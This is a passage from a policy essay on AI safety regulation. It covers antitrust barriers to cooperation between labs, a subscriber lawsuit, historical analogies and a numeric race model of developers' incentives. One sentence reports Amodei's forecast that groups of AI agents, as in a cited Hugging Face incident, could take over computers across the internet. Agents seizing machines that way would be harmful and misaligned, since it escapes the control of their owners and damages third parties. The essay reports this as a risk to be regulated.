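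Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports both statements.

Six days after the essay appeared, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision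 not to wait as proof of intent.

The plaintiffs may lose, since several executives praising the same essay is not obviously an agreement. But companies can see from the suit that asking permission to cooperate can become evidence against them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint safety tests and information sharing, even when clearly beneficial.

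A government rule avoids much of the problem. If a law requires each developer to slow down or pass a test, each can comply without making an agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for a rule that would restrict competition. Developers can therefore ask together for a limit that they could not lawfully impose on one another. This reason for requesting regulation involves no cost advantage, so it is not among the five motives in the first section.

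Experts disagree about how much protection from antitrust law AI developers need to cooperate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Mercatus Center argues that the law should judge a collaboration by whether it harms consumers, for example by suppressing innovation, and not merely by whether competitors have coordinated. That test would probably allow shared research on dangerous behaviour. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development is harder to defend, because it is meant to suppress some innovation.

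A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would exempt developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes a route that does not need Congress. Under a Supreme Court doctrine from 1943, a state can permit a restraint on competition if it clearly adopts the restraint as its own policy and actively supervises it.

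*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Critics can point to the car makers' smog agreement, which the government accused them of using to delay pollution controls. An exemption would be safer if it expired unless renewed and required the companies to show regulators what they had agreed.

### Where the comparison is weakest

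Much of the harm that worries AI developers has not happened, whereas phossy jaw had already disfigured workers when Congress taxed white phosphorus matches. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He may be right, but a forecast does not scare away customers the way an outbreak of food poisoning does.

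DuPont's change of position in 1986 is the best reply to this objection, because it also rested on a forecast. But DuPont could rely on atmospheric models and industry production figures, whereas AI developers agree less about what to measure. They can point to the Hugging Face incident as an observed warning, but they do not yet have data showing a trend.

Another difference is that the most dangerous AI models are also the most valuable. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while powerful models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Philip Morris also depended on its dangerous product, and it wanted a law that let it keep selling cigarettes. AI developers may likewise support testing and disclosure but resist any rule that would keep their best models off the market for long.

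Aviation offers a more hopeful comparison. A faster or larger aircraft can be both more dangerous and more profitable, but regulators require its maker to prove it is safe before it carries passengers. Amodei has this kind of regulation in mind. The investor David Sacks mocked it as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The comparison depends on developers learning to make powerful models safe, because otherwise the choice will be between a dangerous product and no product.

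The most serious difference may be the value of being first. A match maker that used the poison saved only a fraction of a cent a box. An AI developer that skips a precaution might reach a breakthrough before its competitors, and could then extend its lead by using AI to help build better AI.

A simple example shows what this changes. Developers A and B are racing for a breakthrough worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser. At equal speed, each has an even chance of winning and expects to earn 60. Taking care costs a developer 5, and if only one does so, its chance of winning falls to 20%. The table shows what A and B expect to earn in two cases. In the first, there is no danger of disaster. In the second, carelessness by either developer creates a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 100.

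| | No danger of disaster | 10% danger of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither careful | A 60, B 60 | A 50, B 50 |
| Only A careful | A 31, B 84 | A 21, B 74 |
| Both careful | A 55, B 55 | A 55, B 55 |

If A alone takes care, it loses 29, of which only 5 is for the precaution itself and the rest is from the lower chance of winning. A rule that slows both developers equally restores that chance, so a race strengthens the levelling motive. But if there is no danger, both prefer the careless race, worth 60 to each, to the rule, worth 55. They want the rule only if they put the chance of disaster above 5%. In this example, a developer's position depends on its estimate of the risk, so two honest companies can take opposite sides.

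The race also makes cheating more tempting. Even after accounting for the risk of disaster, B gains 19 by secretly dropping its precautions while A keeps to the rule. If an inspector catches one cheat in three, the fine must be more than 57 to deter B, which is over eleven times the cost of the precaution. In the first section's example of a market worth preserving, a fine of six times the cost was enough.

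Developers that are ahead also have a stake in how the rule works. If A starts with an 80% chance of winning, it expects 84 in a race without danger. A speed limit that preserves the order would leave it with 79, while a ceiling on ability that let B catch up would leave it with 55. Amodei writes that pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests the first kind of rule. Karpf agrees with him about the dangers of the race but objects to letting the leading company design the limit. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, goes further and treats the warnings themselves as a convenient way to crush competitors.

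The proposals so far give only limited support to that charge. New York's law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's testing requirement would apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power. Neither would burden most start-ups. Companies just behind the leaders have the most to fear, because they would pay for the same evaluators from smaller revenues and might have to stay in second place.

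### The closest historical case

On the scale used for the earlier industries, the condition that a rule is likely clearly holds for AI developers, since three states have passed one, and the other five conditions hold partly. The chemical makers of 2009–16 rate the same, except that their law could reach all their serious rivals. They also faced a growing number of state laws and an argument over preemption like the one now under way for AI. But chemical companies were not competing for one large prize, and a federal regulator could ban a foreign chemical at the border.

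Foreign bribery is the closer match to AI. Exporters bid for contracts that only one company could win, so a firm that broke the rule could take the whole sale, which was worth far more than a small saving in costs. The temptation to cheat returned with every new contract, as it will with every new model, and the rivals that were hardest to check were abroad. Governments also feared losing business if they acted first.

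The AI problem is harder than the bribery problem in two ways. Companies knew how to avoid paying bribes, but nobody fully knows how to make a powerful model safe. American exporters had also lived under a criminal law against bribery for twenty years before the treaty, while AI developers have only begun to live with disclosure rules, so the developers have less reason to want their rivals bound by duties they do not yet bear themselves.

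The bribery convention also depended on American prosecutors' reach over foreign companies. The US government has some influence over Chinese developers because they need American chips and customers. It has much less influence over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
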